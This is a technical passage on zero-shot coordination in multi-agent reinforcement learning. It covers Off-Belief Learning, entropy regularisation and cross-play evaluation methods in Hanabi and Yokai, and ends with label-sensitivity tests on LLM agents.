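Hu and colleagues proved that for any starting policy π₀ and any temperature above zero, there is exactly one π₁. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last decision, an action's value depends only on the rules and on π₀, so the formula gives one set of probabilities. The probabilities at the previous decision depend on those and on π₀, so they are also unique, and the same reasoning applies back to the first move. Equally good actions get equal probability, so the policy doesn't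 need a tie-breaking rule.

Agents that compute π₁ separately will therefore play together as well as copies of a single agent would. Unlike Other-Play, the method doesn't need a list of the game's symmetries. If π₀ treats symmetric moves alike, relabelling the game leaves π₀ unchanged, so the single π₁ derived from it is unchanged too.

The guarantee holds only if the game has limited length and the parties use the same π₀ and T. At the first level, the requirement on π₀ is fairly weak in a game like Hanabi, where everyone sees every move. Any starting policy that ignores private information leads to the same beliefs, and therefore to optimal grounded play as T approaches zero.

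A starting policy that does use private information can carry a convention into every run. Suppose π₀'s Alice turns the bulb on for a dog and off for a cat. Bob will learn to read the bulb by this code, and Alice will use it because it earns 10 points, while removing the barrier earns only 5. Every seed will score 10 in both self-play and cross-play. Another laboratory could start from the opposite code and get the same perfect scores, but agents from the two laboratories would lose 10 points whenever they relied on the bulb together. Both laboratories would have the shared-convention problem even though the theorem holds in each.

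The theorem also requires that only one player acts at a time. If two players choose simultaneously and earn 1 point for matching, neither has a past move to interpret, so Off-Belief Learning becomes ordinary self-play and can settle on either matching choice. Hu and colleagues fix this by putting the simultaneous moves in an order and hiding each one until all the players have chosen. The player who goes second then treats the hidden first move as if it came from π₀. This restores uniqueness, but the result can depend on the order.

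The effect of the order is easy to calculate in the three-action game, where the players score 2 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, −2 if one chooses 1 and the other 2, and 1 if either chooses action 3. Suppose that π₀ is random, T is close to zero and seat 1 goes first. The player in seat 2 expects 1/3 from action 1 or 2 and 1 from action 3, so it takes action 3. The player in seat 1 then gets 1 whatever it does, so it chooses at random. If seat 2 goes first instead, the two roles are swapped.

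If two parties use opposite orders, one seating pairs two players who act at random and average 5/9, and the other pairs two players who take action 3 and earn 1. Their cross-play score is the average of the two, about 0.78, although each party's own runs agree perfectly and earn 1.

### Higher levels

Grounded play has limits in Hanabi because hints are scarce. Level 1 agents knew both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. For about 28%, they knew only the rank, usually when every possible colour was safe to play. They gave so many hints that they ran low on hint tokens, and late in the game they sometimes risked a spare life by playing an unknown card.

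Hu and colleagues then repeated the procedure with level 1 as the new π₀. Level 2 agents interpret past moves as if a level 1 player had made them. For example, if a level 1 player passes up a move that looks good, it probably knows something that makes the move bad. Level 3 starts from level 2 in the same way. Hu and colleagues proved that a new level can score lower than the previous one by at most T/*e* per step of the game, where *e* is about 2.718, so the possible loss disappears as T approaches zero.

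Conventions return at these levels, but their origin is traceable. To get its partner to play a card, a level 1 agent names the card's colour or rank first, whichever is more likely to leave the partner with a card it can identify as playable. At level 2, the partner can therefore infer something about the card from which one is named first. Later levels reinforce and refine these signals. In principle, a partner could reconstruct them from the rules, π₀ and the number of levels.

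In practice, the computation is only approximate. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained one neural network to predict the hidden cards and another to choose moves. The agent samples a hand that fits its observations and learns from a simulated continuation of the game. The seeds agreed closely, though errors can build up. In the cat-and-dog game, the bulb should stay meaningless at every level, because a level 1 Alice is equally likely to turn it on for either pet, but Hu and colleagues' runs began to diverge at higher levels. They attribute this to situations that are rare in training, where small errors grow from one level to the next, and suggest raising the temperature.

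Off-Belief Learning also scored nearly the same in self-play and cross-play in three-player Hanabi, where Hu and colleagues trained ten seeds per method and formed cross-play teams from three different runs. Level 1 scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, and level 4 scored 23.38 and 23.02. Other-Play fell from 23.98 to 17.36.

### High entropy regularisation

Entropy measures how random a choice is. For a policy π at one decision, it is −Σ π(*a*) log π(*a*), which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Reinforcement learning programs often add a bonus for entropy, scaled by an entropy coefficient α, so that agents keep exploring.

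Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) proved in *High entropy leads to symmetry equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, a revision of their 2025 paper, that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for α, the weight of the entropy bonus. Above that threshold, training converges to the same symmetry-equivariant policy from any starting policy.

The proof starts with the case where only the bonus matters. Training then has a single resting point, the policy that chooses uniformly at random. Adding rewards that are small compared with the bonus moves this point slightly without creating another one nearby. A policy that starts far away moves towards the random policy until it is close, and from there its distance to the resting point keeps shrinking. Relabelling the resting point by a symmetry of the game also gives a resting point, and since there is only one, the relabelling must leave it unchanged.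 As with Off-Belief Learning, nobody has to list the symmetries beforehand.

A policy this close to random usually plays badly. Forkel and colleagues therefore have each agent take its most probable action after training, breaking ties at random. This step, which they call greedification, keeps the policy symmetric and can raise its score considerably.

At a resting point in a one-move game, π(*a*) is proportional to exp(Q(*a*) / α), where Q(*a*) is the average payoff of action *a* against the partner. Solving this equation for the three-action game, with both agents following the same policy, gives a threshold of about 1.1 for α. Below the threshold there are two more resting points, one favouring action 1 and the other action 2, and seeds can end up at either. With α at 1.2, the agents take action 3 about 44% of the time and each of the others about 28%, for an average of 0.69 points. Always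 taking the most probable action, action 3, raises the average to 1, the best any symmetric policy can do.

### What the entropy proof covers

The proof is about tabular policies, which store a separate adjustable number for every action in every possible history, whereas in a neural network, changing the policy for one situation affects many others. The proof also treats training as a continuous flow, in which the policy follows the exact gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) in infinitely small steps, but real programs take finite steps and estimate the gradient from a sample of games.

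An earlier version of the paper also claimed that training in discrete steps with noisy estimates would almost surely converge. An erratum in the revised paper withdraws this claim because the proof contained an error. Forkel and colleagues still think the claim is true but have not been able to repair the proof.

The theorem also depends on how the bonus enters training. In the standard update, an agent gets credit for the randomness of each decision only at that decision. The theorem fails for methods that count future randomness as part of the reward. Forkel and colleagues show this with a version of the three-action game in which a payoff of 2 leads to a second round with ten actions that do nothing. If agents get credit for being random in that round, they have an extra reason to match on action 1 or on action 2 to reach it, so a larger bonus encourages them to break the symmetry.

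### Results in Hanabi

The proof does not cover the neural networks that play Hanabi, so the method has to be tested on them experimentally. Forkel and colleagues used independent PPO, a standard algorithm in which each agent learns from its own observations. They tried ten coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10 in the two-player game, and 0.05 gave the best cross-play score. They then trained new seeds at 0.05 so that the reported score would not come from the runs used to choose the coefficient.

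The table shows self-play scores followed by cross-play scores, after greedification. The high coefficient is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. The last column is for a network whose memory records only what all the players can see.

| Players | Seeds per method | Coefficient 0.01 | High coefficient | High coefficient, public memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.49 / 24.46 |
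| 3 | 4 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.66 / 24.55 |
| 4 | 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 24.55 / 24.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 | 23.73 / 23.59 |

With the low coefficient, larger teams of independently trained agents score almost nothing, though each agent scores over 24 with the partners it trained with. The high coefficient recovers nearly all of those points with little loss in self-play. Small gaps between self-play and cross-play scores remain with three or more players, which Forkel and colleagues take as a sign that their coefficients were slightly below the threshold.

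The same paper's reimplementation of Off-Belief Learning scored 24.35 in two-player self-play and 24.30 in cross-play at level 6, nearly the same as the entropy method. The entropy method needs much less compute. Training one two-player seed took more than 40 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 240 for Off-Belief Learning.

Four seeds is a small sample, and the low-coefficient scores vary widely. Another experiment used the same coefficient of 0.01 and, judging by the published settings, the same network, but its four other seeds averaged 22.78 in two-player cross-play instead of 15.45. The two-player improvement may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table. The results with more players are harder to attribute to chance because the low-coefficient scores are close to zero in those games.

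That experiment varied a setting called λ, which controls how far training relies on the rewards the agents actually receive and how far on a critic, a network that predicts future rewards. Lower values rely more on the critic. At a coefficient of 0.05, Forkel and colleagues obtained these scores in two-player Hanabi:

| λ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.8 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
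| 0.9 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 0.95 | 24.31 | 24.23 |
| 1.0 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

An inaccurate critic may assign too high a value to one colour or code and push the agents towards it, even though the game is symmetric. So the same coefficient can give a cross-play score of 8 or 24, depending on a setting that barely affects self-play. At λ = 1.0, agents from different seeds agree completely but play badly. Readers therefore need to consider the self-play and cross-play scores as well as the gap between them when that gap is small.

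### Games where the method agrees on the wrong policy

Even a policy that every seed reaches, and that breaks no symmetry, can be far from the best symmetric one. Forkel and colleagues show this with a one-move game in which two players score only if they choose the same action. Matching on action 1 or action 2 pays 3, and matching on action 3 pays 2:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
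| **Action 1** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Action 2** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Action 3** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Against a nearly random partner, actions 1 and 2 are each worth about 1 point and action 3 about 0.67. The method therefore makes actions 1 and 2 equally likely and action 3 less likely. After greedification, each agent picks 1 or 2 at random, so they match half the time and average 1.5 points. They would earn 2 if both always took action 3, the only one they can single out without labels.

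The lever game has the same structure. Against a random partner, each 1.0 lever is worth slightly more than the 0.9 lever, so the entropy method leads both players to choose randomly among the nine 1.0 levers and score 0.11 on average. Off-Belief Learning with a random π₀ does the same, because the player who moves second treats the hidden first move as random. Other-Play finds the 0.9 lever, so it does better on this game than the other two methods, even though they have uniqueness theorems and it does not.

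Training with an entropy bonus fails in the cat-and-dog game for a different reason. Forkel and colleagues used a version in which Bob gets 1 point for declining to guess, and tried penalties of 3 and 8 points for removing the barrier. The best symmetric policy is to remove it in both cases, which scores 7 points with the smaller penalty and 2 with the larger. But the entropy bonus also makes Bob's actions more random, so Alice cannot rely on him to guess correctly even when he can see the pet.

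Whether that matters depends on how many points removing the barrier deducts. At the game's resting points, the bulb codes disappear once α is above about 8. If removing the barrier deducts 3 points, it stays Alice's most probable action until α reaches about 17, so any value between 8 and 17 gives agreement on the best symmetric policy. If it deducts 8 points, it stays her most probable action only until α reaches about 4, and by the time the codes have disappeared she prefers to end the game for 1 point. Greedification would make Bob reliable again, but Alice has already learned not to give up points for his help. Off-Belief Learning would remove the barrier even for 8 points, because its Alice expects a competent Bob.

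The problem also occurs outside toy examples. In Yokai, a cooperative card game in which players peek at face-down cards and move them to group the colours, Forkel and colleagues found that when the coefficient was high enough to lead every seed to the same policy, that policy was extremely poor, even after greedification.

Later results have also been mixed. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) applied the method to three other environments. In a Card Alignment Game, a gap between self-play and cross-play scores remained even at a coefficient of 100,000. In Level-Based Foraging, where agents team up to collect food, the two scores were close for several coefficients, but the self-play score was always higher. In OvercookedV2, cross-play scores matched self-play scores only after self-play scores had become much worse.

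The result at 100,000 does not contradict the theorem that guarantees a finite threshold, because the theorem does not cover neural networks. Greedification, which means always taking the most probable action, may also be part of the cause. When the bonus is enormous, all actions are almost equally likely, so tiny training errors can determine which one is most probable. Seeds with nearly identical policies can then choose different actions.

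### Whether convergence is the goal

For zero-shot coordination, a method that always leads to one good policy is close to a complete solution, since agreement is what the parties wanted. The parties still have to agree on the inputs, such as π₀, the temperature and the number of levels, or the entropy coefficient, but that is far less than agreeing on a plan for every situation. The results of Wolski and colleagues suggest that agents can still agree despite some differences in programming.

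A partner that did not run the algorithm should not be expected to arrive at the same policy. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning as methods built to improve cross-play between runs of one algorithm, and it defines cross-play between two different algorithms separately. Off-Belief Learning agents score much lower with Rank Bot than with Off-Belief Learning agents from other seeds.

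Hu and colleagues argue that the gains from Off-Belief Learning carry over directly to play with unfamiliar agents and with people, which they call support for the "ZSC hypothesis". Their two-player scores with Clone Bot do rise with each level. In three-player games, the score with Clone Bot peaked at 14.09 at level 2 and then fell to 13.88, a difference well within the margin of error, while cross-play between seeds kept rising. Better agreement between seeds can therefore accompany better play with other agents without guaranteeing it.

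To judge whether a shared policy is arbitrary, it is more useful to know why the seeds agree than that they agree. Level 1 of Off-Belief Learning has the strongest case for not being arbitrary, because a stranger who knows the rules can understand all its moves without knowing the algorithm. It scores about 21 in two-player Hanabi. The high-entropy agents score over 24, so they almost certainly get some of their points by reading more into each other's moves than the rules guarantee. Where the theorem applies, it rules out codes that depend on particular colours but, like Other-Play, still allows a general preference for rank hints over colour hints.

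Even the random policy behind both methods depends on a programmer's choices. In the game with payoffs of 3, 3 and 2, suppose the program lists action 3 twice, as two buttons with the same effect. A random partner now takes action 3 half the time, so choosing it earns 1 point on average, while choosing action 1 or 2 earns 0.75. Both methods switch to action 3 and earn 2 points instead of 1.5, although only the list of buttons has changed. Seeds that share a list will learn the same policy either way. Another team that listed the button once would train agents that never choose action 3, and those agents would score zero with agents that always choose it.

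## Running the cross-play test: seeds, implementations and error bars

Agents trained from different seeds of the same program can all agree because they share a list of buttons, and comparing them with each other will not reveal this cause. Evaluators still compare seeds first, because an algorithm whose own runs conflict has already failed the test. If the runs agree, evaluators then change the program and check whether the agents still agree.

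### From training runs to a matrix

The evaluator fixes all the settings before training the seeds that will be scored. The final score excludes the runs used to choose the settings, because the chosen settings may have done well in those runs partly by luck.

Next, the evaluator removes policies that score below a set minimum in self-play. Two agents that can't play the game score badly together whatever their conventions, so their cross-play score doesn't measure how well they coordinate. The evaluator should choose the minimum before looking at any cross-play results, because someone who chooses it afterwards could also use it to remove competent policies that coordinate badly with the others. The evaluator should also publish the minimum and the number of policies that fell below it.

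The remaining policies then play each other in every combination and in both seatings, which takes little time compared with training. In *Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi*, Forkel and Foerster (2025) filled matrices of 40 by 40 policies with 5,000 games per entry. In the revised version, by Forkel and colleagues, 5,000 games take about a quarter of a second, so a whole matrix takes roughly seven minutes, while training a single policy can take 40 hours. With that many games, luck in the deal hardly affects an entry, and almost all the uncertainty comes from which policies the training runs happened to produce.

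The evaluator should publish the whole matrix before averaging it, because very different matrices can have the same average.

### Clusters and the worst partner

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, found two clear clusters in their cross-play matrix. Their agents played hint-guess, in which each player holds five cards, each with a number and a letter, and both players can see both hands. One player also knows which of the partner's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a hint. The team scores 1 point if the partner guesses correctly.

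Ma and colleagues trained agents by self-play with five network designs. For four of them, cross-play scores were near chance and showed no visible pattern in the matrix. The fifth design takes each possible action as an input alongside the cards, and its agents fell into two groups. One group hinted with the card most like the target, and the other with a card that had nothing in common with it. Agents scored almost as well with others in their group as with their training partners, and close to zero with the other group.

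Suppose ten agents form two groups of five, with perfect scores within each group and zero between them. Each agent succeeds with four of its nine partners, so the average cross-play score is 0.44. Ten agents that coordinate partly with every partner could have the same average, but their problem would be different. The order of the seeds is arbitrary, so the evaluator may need to reorder the rows and columns of the cross-play matrix before the groups become visible.

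A cluster can also consist of a single agent, like the worst of the twelve trained with SAD and Other-Play. Hu and colleagues reported scores with and without the worst agent for all four methods, so the earlier calculation of how it did with the others can be repeated for each:

| Method | All twelve agents | Without the worst | Worst agent with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.02 | about 0 |
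| SAD with Other-Play | 15.32 | 18.28 | about 0.5 |
| SAD with card prediction | 17.65 | 21.09 | about 0.5 |
| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 22.07 | 22.49 | about 20 |

The agent missing from the third row was strong in self-play. The method's twelve self-play scores averaged 24.09 with a standard error of 0.03, which is only possible if every score was above about 23.7. The agent would have passed any reasonable self-play threshold, yet it scored almost nothing with the other agents. Excluding it removes the kind of conflict that cross-play is supposed to find.

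Excluding the worst agent also changes the comparison between methods. Adding Other-Play to card prediction raises the cross-play score by 4.4 points with all twelve agents, but by only 1.4 without the worst one, so most of the benefit came from avoiding one incompatible run. Hu and colleagues reported both averages, and a reader needs the full one to see this.

### Why the usual standard error is too small

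With eight seeds, the matrix has 56 off-diagonal entries. Researchers usually calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of these entries by the square root of 56. This is incorrect because the entries aren't independent. One seed with an unusual convention lowers 14 of them at once.

The earlier formula for mixed conventions shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose 80% of seeds adopt one convention and 20% another, matching pairs score 24, and mismatched pairs score 4. The expected cross-play score is 17.6. Let V be the variance of one pair's score, which is about 87, and C the covariance of two pairs that share a seed, which is about 23. Eight seeds make 28 pairs, and each pair shares a seed with 12 others, so the variance of the matrix average is

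(V + 12C) / 28 ≈ 13

The true standard error is the square root of this, 3.6 points. The usual calculation gives about 1.2, a third of the correct value.

In the revised version of their paper, Forkel and colleagues propose an estimator that uses each seed only once. For a two-player game, the evaluator trains 2*m* seeds, divides them into *m* separate pairs and averages the two seatings of each pair. This gives *m* independent scores X₁ to X_m, for which the ordinary formulas are valid:

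mean = (X₁ + … + X_m) / m

standard error = √[ Σ (X_j − mean)² / (m(m − 1)) ]

Eight seeds therefore yield four independent samples, not 56. In the example, the standard error of their mean is 4.7 points, which is larger than 3.6 because this method uses only 4 of the 28 pairs. The average of the whole matrix is more precise and, as Forkel and colleagues point out, unbiased, but its usual error bar is wrong. To keep all the pairs, an evaluator can use the jackknife, which leaves out each seed in turn and calculates the standard error from how much the average changes.

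Larger teams need more seeds, because each independent sample requires a separate seed for every player. Forkel and colleagues trained five seeds for five-player Hanabi, which is enough for one independent team. For one of their networks, they reported a cross-play score of 21.27 with a standard error of 0.12. But that error comes from the 120 ways of seating one agent from each of the same five seeds, so it is almost no guide to what five new seeds would score.

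Error bars also need correct labels. For one setting of λ, the same paper reports a two-player cross-play score of 7.94 with a standard error of 9.60. The standard error of twelve scores between 0 and 25 can't exceed about 3.8 under the usual formula, so 9.60 must be a standard deviation, which measures how much the pairs differ and does not shrink with more pairs.

### How many seeds to train

If 80% of an algorithm's runs adopt one convention, the chance that five seeds all adopt it is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. One evaluator in three would see no conflict and report a cross-play score as high as the self-play score. The risk falls slowly as the number of seeds grows, especially if the second convention is rare:

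| Seeds | Chance of missing a convention used by 20% of runs | Chance of missing one used by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 86% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 8 | 17% | 66% |
| 12 | 7% | 54% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 21% |

Bringing the chance below 5% takes 14 seeds in the first case and 59 in the second. If five seeds all agree, an evaluator still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a second convention that appears in up to 45% of runs. Wang and colleagues used five seeds for each pair of cities in their driving tests.

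A better error bar does not solve this problem. If all the seeds in a sample happen to agree, their scores barely vary and any standard error will be close to zero. The two sets of Hanabi seeds that Forkel and colleagues trained with apparently identical settings may be an example. One set averaged 22.78 in cross-play with a standard deviation of just 0.79, yet the other averaged 15.45.

Running more seeds also can't expose a convention that the program pushes every run towards. To find one, the evaluator has to change the program.

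### Other-Play in 22 implementations

Wolski and colleagues made the first systematic test of this kind. They paired agents from different implementations of one algorithm, Other-Play, in the game Yokai, and called the average score cross-implementation cross-play.

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) turns the card game Yokai into a test of cooperation with strangers. In the smallest version, nine cards in three colours lie face down, and the team wins if the cards of each colour end up connected. On each turn, a player peeks at two cards and moves one, then either turns over a hint card or places a face-up one on one of the nine cards. A hint can show several colours, and the rules don't require it to be true.

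A player can also end the game at the start of a turn. A winning team gets 5 points for each hint card still face down, 2 for each turned over but not placed, and 1 for each placed correctly, and loses 1 for each placed wrongly. The two-player game has four hint cards, so a winning team that places all of them correctly scores 4. To score more, the players must end the game before they have seen everything and infer the rest from each other's moves. For example, a player who puts one card next to another may be signalling that their colours match.

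Different runs do disagree in this game. With help remembering the cards they had seen, Ruhdorfer and colleagues' two-player self-play agents scored 7.5 with their own partners and 1.6 in cross-play. With Other-Play, the scores were 6.6 and 4.8.

Wolski and colleagues trained their agents with independent PPO, the algorithm behind the high-entropy results in Hanabi. They began with three types of network and entropy coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. Two of the networks, called GRU and LSTM, are recurrent, which means that they carry a memory from one move to the next. The third was a feedforward network, which has no such memory and did much worse. They then varied eight more details that can affect this kind of training:

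| Detail | What it controls |
|---|---|
| λ | How far training relies on the critic's predictions |
| Learning rate schedule | Whether training steps shrink over time or stay the same size |
| Gradient clipping | Whether there is a limit on the size of each update |
| Value clipping | Whether there is a limit on how fast the critic's predictions change |
| Weight initialisation | Which of two methods (Xavier or orthogonal) sets the network's starting weights |
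| Hidden layers | How deep the network is |
| Minibatches | How many portions each batch of experience is split into |
| Discount factor | How much later rewards count |

Wolski and colleagues started with 22 implementations and eight seeds for each, or 176 policies. Each policy took up to nine hours to train on one graphics processor. They discarded every implementation with an average self-play score below 5. Their scores suggest they used the nine-card game. If so, this threshold is just above what a winning team gets for placing every hint correctly. Eleven implementations passed, all with recurrent networks, leaving 88 policies.

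| Paired agents | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same implementation | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

Wolski and colleagues conclude that inter-seed cross-play is a reasonable substitute for the more resource-intensive test. They limit the conclusion to one game, one learning algorithm and one method for zero-shot coordination. It is not yet known whether it also applies to Off-Belief Learning or to methods based on Q-learning.

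### How much the equal scores prove

The two averages are very close, but the study could have missed a modest difference. Wolski and colleagues used the estimator from Forkel and colleagues, so eight seeds give four pairs within each implementation, or 44 pairs across the eleven implementations. Between implementations, each seed meets one seed from each of the other ten, which makes 440 pairs. The intervals are about as wide as they should be for 44 and 440 independent samples. But each seed appears in ten of the 440 pairs, so they are not independent and the second interval is probably too narrow. Even if both intervals are correct, the true difference could be about a third of a point.

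Three of the eight seeds in one implementation were noticeably weaker than the rest. These seeds affect the expected average equally whether every seed plays every other, which is the usual method, or the seeds are split into four separate pairs. Each seed takes part in 7 of the 28 possible pairs or in one of the four separate pairs, which is a quarter either way. Separate pairs make the error bar more accurate, but they don't solve the problem Wolski and colleagues suggest, that the usual method would give the weak seeds too much influence.

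The formula for mixed conventions helps to interpret the small difference. Suppose the seeds of one implementation adopt the various conventions in shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and those of another in shares q₁, q₂ and so on. If matching pairs score H and mismatched pairs score L, the average score within the two implementations exceeds the score between them by

½ (H − L) × [ (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … ]

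This gap is zero only if both implementations produce the same mix of conventions. Small differences in the mix have little effect because the formula squares them. Suppose one implementation splits 60 to 40 between two conventions, the other splits 40 to 60, and a match is worth 5 points more than a mismatch. The gap is then only 0.2 points, which the study could easily have missed. With splits of 80 to 20 and 20 to 80, the gap would be 1.8 points, which would have been hard to miss if many of the implementations differed that much.

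So the result is good evidence that these details did not push different implementations towards very different conventions. But the formula also gives zero if every implementation produces the same arbitrary convention in every run, so a small gap between implementations can't show that an outsider would share the convention.

The implementations were also more alike than programs by separate groups would be, because one team made them by changing selected details. Treutlein and colleagues imagined parties that share only an algorithm's high-level ideas. Such parties might even disagree about which symmetries Other-Play should use. Ruhdorfer and colleagues got a cross-play score of 4.8 when they shuffled the colours and rotated the grid. When they only shuffled the colours, as researchers do in Hanabi, the self-play score rose to 7.6 but the cross-play score fell to 2.1.

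### Networks and entropy coefficients in Hanabi

Experiments in Hanabi show that implementation details can matter a lot. The four network designs in the Other-Play experiment had one or two ordinary layers before the recurrent ones, with or without a shortcut around the recurrent layers. Only 24 of the 132 ordered pairs shared a design, so the published averages mostly reflect pairs of agents with different networks. The simplest design produced the most compatible agents, but with only three seeds per design, the effect of the network is hard to separate from random variation between seeds.

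Forkel and Foerster compared networks more thoroughly. For each of three designs, two recurrent and one feedforward, they trained four seeds at each of their ten entropy coefficients and paired all 40 policies. At high enough coefficients, agents trained with different coefficients were almost perfectly compatible. The theorem about high entropy does not guarantee this, because it establishes a single policy for each coefficient, and those policies could differ. People using this method in Hanabi may therefore not need to agree on an exact coefficient, as long as they all choose a high enough one.

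The feedforward agents did much worse in cross-play than the recurrent ones, although nearly all the designs and coefficients gave self-play scores above 24. Forkel and Foerster suggest this is because feedforward agents see only their latest observation and their partner's last action, so they need very specialised codes to fit enough information into a single move, and these codes differ between seeds.

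These matrices don't include any pairings of a feedforward agent with a recurrent one. They show that network type affects how well seeds agree, but not whether agents with different network types can cooperate. Wolski and colleagues couldn't test this either, because their feedforward agents failed the self-play threshold. Their finding that implementation details made no difference therefore applies to a narrower range of networks than the 22 implementations suggest.

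### Details that never changed

None of the details Wolski and colleagues list changes how the game labels its actions or presents its observations. In Ruhdorfer and colleagues' program, agents choose from a fixed list of roughly 1,000 to 3,000 actions and can see each card's identification number. These numbers are unrelated to the colours, which the program assigns at random in every game.

The agents could still use the numbers to divide up the work. Suppose the first player always peeks at the lowest-numbered cards it hasn't seen and the second player at the highest-numbered ones. They would rarely look at the same card, and each could predict what the other would learn next. Other-Play as Ruhdorfer and colleagues set it up would not discourage this convention, because it shuffles the colours and rotates the grid but leaves the card numbers unchanged.

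If all 88 policies divided the cards this way, they would cooperate as well between implementations as within them. An agent whose program numbered the cards in a different order would peek at cards its partner had already seen and misjudge what its partner knew. Numbering the cards differently for the two partners would expose the problem, unlike changing the network, the learning rate or the number of seeds.

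## Relabelling the game between training runs

Agents that divide up the Yokai cards by number can cooperate only if their programs number the cards in the same order. To test whether agents rely on labels like these, an evaluator can give every training run its own randomly relabelled copy of the game. Lever 1 in one copy may be lever 7 in another, and red cards may be blue. After training, the evaluator translates the policies back to a common set of labels and pairs them. The relabelling leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, so if the agents score lower than in ordinary cross-play, they were relying on the labels.

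### The label-free coordination game

Hu and colleagues never formally defined their assumption that the parties have no common labels. Treutlein and colleagues did so with the label-free coordination game, whose players are the parties themselves and whose strategies are learning algorithms. It has four steps:

1. Each party receives a copy of the game with the states, actions and observations renumbered in a random order.
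2. Each party runs its algorithm on its own copy and obtains a joint policy, with one part for each seat.
3. Both joint policies are translated back into the labels of the original game.
4. One party supplies the agent for the first seat, the other supplies the agent for the second, and the two agents play.

Let D be the original game, f(D) and g(D) the two parties' copies, and f⁻¹ and g⁻¹ the translations back. If both parties use the algorithm σ, its value is

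U(σ) = average of J(π₁, π′₂), where π = f⁻¹(σ(f(D))) and π′ = g⁻¹(σ(g(D)))

The average covers all relabellings f and g, drawn independently, and all the randomness in training. The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm with the highest U.

The relabelling can also swap the players. If a game treats both players alike, the agents can't use a rule such as "player 2 gives way to player 1", because they may disagree about which of them is player 1.

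In the lever game, relabelling reverses the ranking of two rules. Taking the lowest-numbered 1.0 lever scores 1.0 without relabelling but only 0.11 with it, because the agents then number the levers differently. Taking the 0.9 lever scores 0.9 either way.

### Relabelling agents after training

In their experiments, Treutlein and colleagues used a simpler test that works on agents that have already finished training. They trained every policy on the same copy of the game and applied random symmetries to the policies before pairing them. If π and π′ come from separate runs, the score is

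average over φ and ψ of J(φ(π₁), ψ(π′₂))

where φ and ψ are independently drawn symmetries of the game. An evaluator can score the same pair under many symmetries without training anything again.

This permutation test gives the same expected score as the label-free game if the learning algorithm is equivariant, meaning that relabelling the game relabels the policies the algorithm produces but doesn't change how likely it is to produce each one. Treutlein and colleagues expected this to hold for neural networks that start from random weights and receive each action or observation as a separate input, but left the proof to future work.

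They also proved that ordinary cross-play has the same expected score for an equivariant algorithm, so permuting the policies only makes the estimate less noisy. A real difference between the ordinary and permuted scores therefore suggests that the algorithm is not equivariant. The lowest-number rule, for example, scores 1.0 in ordinary cross-play but 0.11 when the policies are permuted.

When the algorithm isn't equivariant, the permutation test can still miss the problem. This can happen with the earlier program, which rates every lever at zero and breaks ties in favour of the lowest number, if it does no random exploration. If lever 1 is the 0.9 lever, every run pulls it, earns 0.9 and never tries another. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so the permuted score is also 0.9.

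In the label-free game, each party's lever 1 is the 0.9 lever only one time in ten. Both parties choose the 0.9 lever with probability 0.01, which contributes 0.009 to the average. Both choose a 1.0 lever with probability 0.81, and they match in a ninth of those cases, which contributes 0.09. The true average is therefore about 0.10, and the permutation test gives nine times that.

An evaluator who has not yet trained any agents can avoid this error by relabelling the game before each run. This takes no more training than the ordinary test, because each seed needs its own training run anyway.

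### Recolouring Hanabi

In Hanabi, the evaluator runs the permutation test by recolouring one player's view of the game, as Other-Play does during training. The five colours can be arranged in 120 ways, and only the difference between the two players' colourings matters, so each pairing has 120 versions to test. Playing 5,000 games of one version takes a quarter of a second, so all 120 take about half a minute.

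Suppose every seed has learned the same colour code, in which each of the five colours tells the partner to take a different action. Ordinary cross-play would show perfect agreement. On average, a random recolouring leaves only one of the five colours in place, and it leaves all five in place once in 120 times, so partners would misread most hints.

The test can be run with a single trained policy by pairing it with recoloured copies of itself. Its average score across these pairings is its Other-Play value. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as breaking symmetry incompatibly when this value is lower than its self-play score.

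Recolouring does not change every label in the program. Agents might also depend on the order in which the program lists their actions, and only relabelling before training would change that order.

### When the labels have meaning

Agents built on language models can play differently depending on the words used as labels. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with the cat-and-dog game, in which Alice can signal with a light or give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet. They prompted each model 100 times from the same point in the game. They then renamed the signals from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light", and in a separate test translated the whole description into German.

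Neither change affected the payoffs, but both changed how the models played. With the coloured lights, OpenAI's GPT models removed the barrier more often. Qwen3-14B, a small model that had almost always removed it, more often ended the game for 1 point, and did so even more in the German version. These agents are not equivariant, so the evaluator needs to relabel the game in the prompt. This is easy because the agents learn the game from its description and need no further training.

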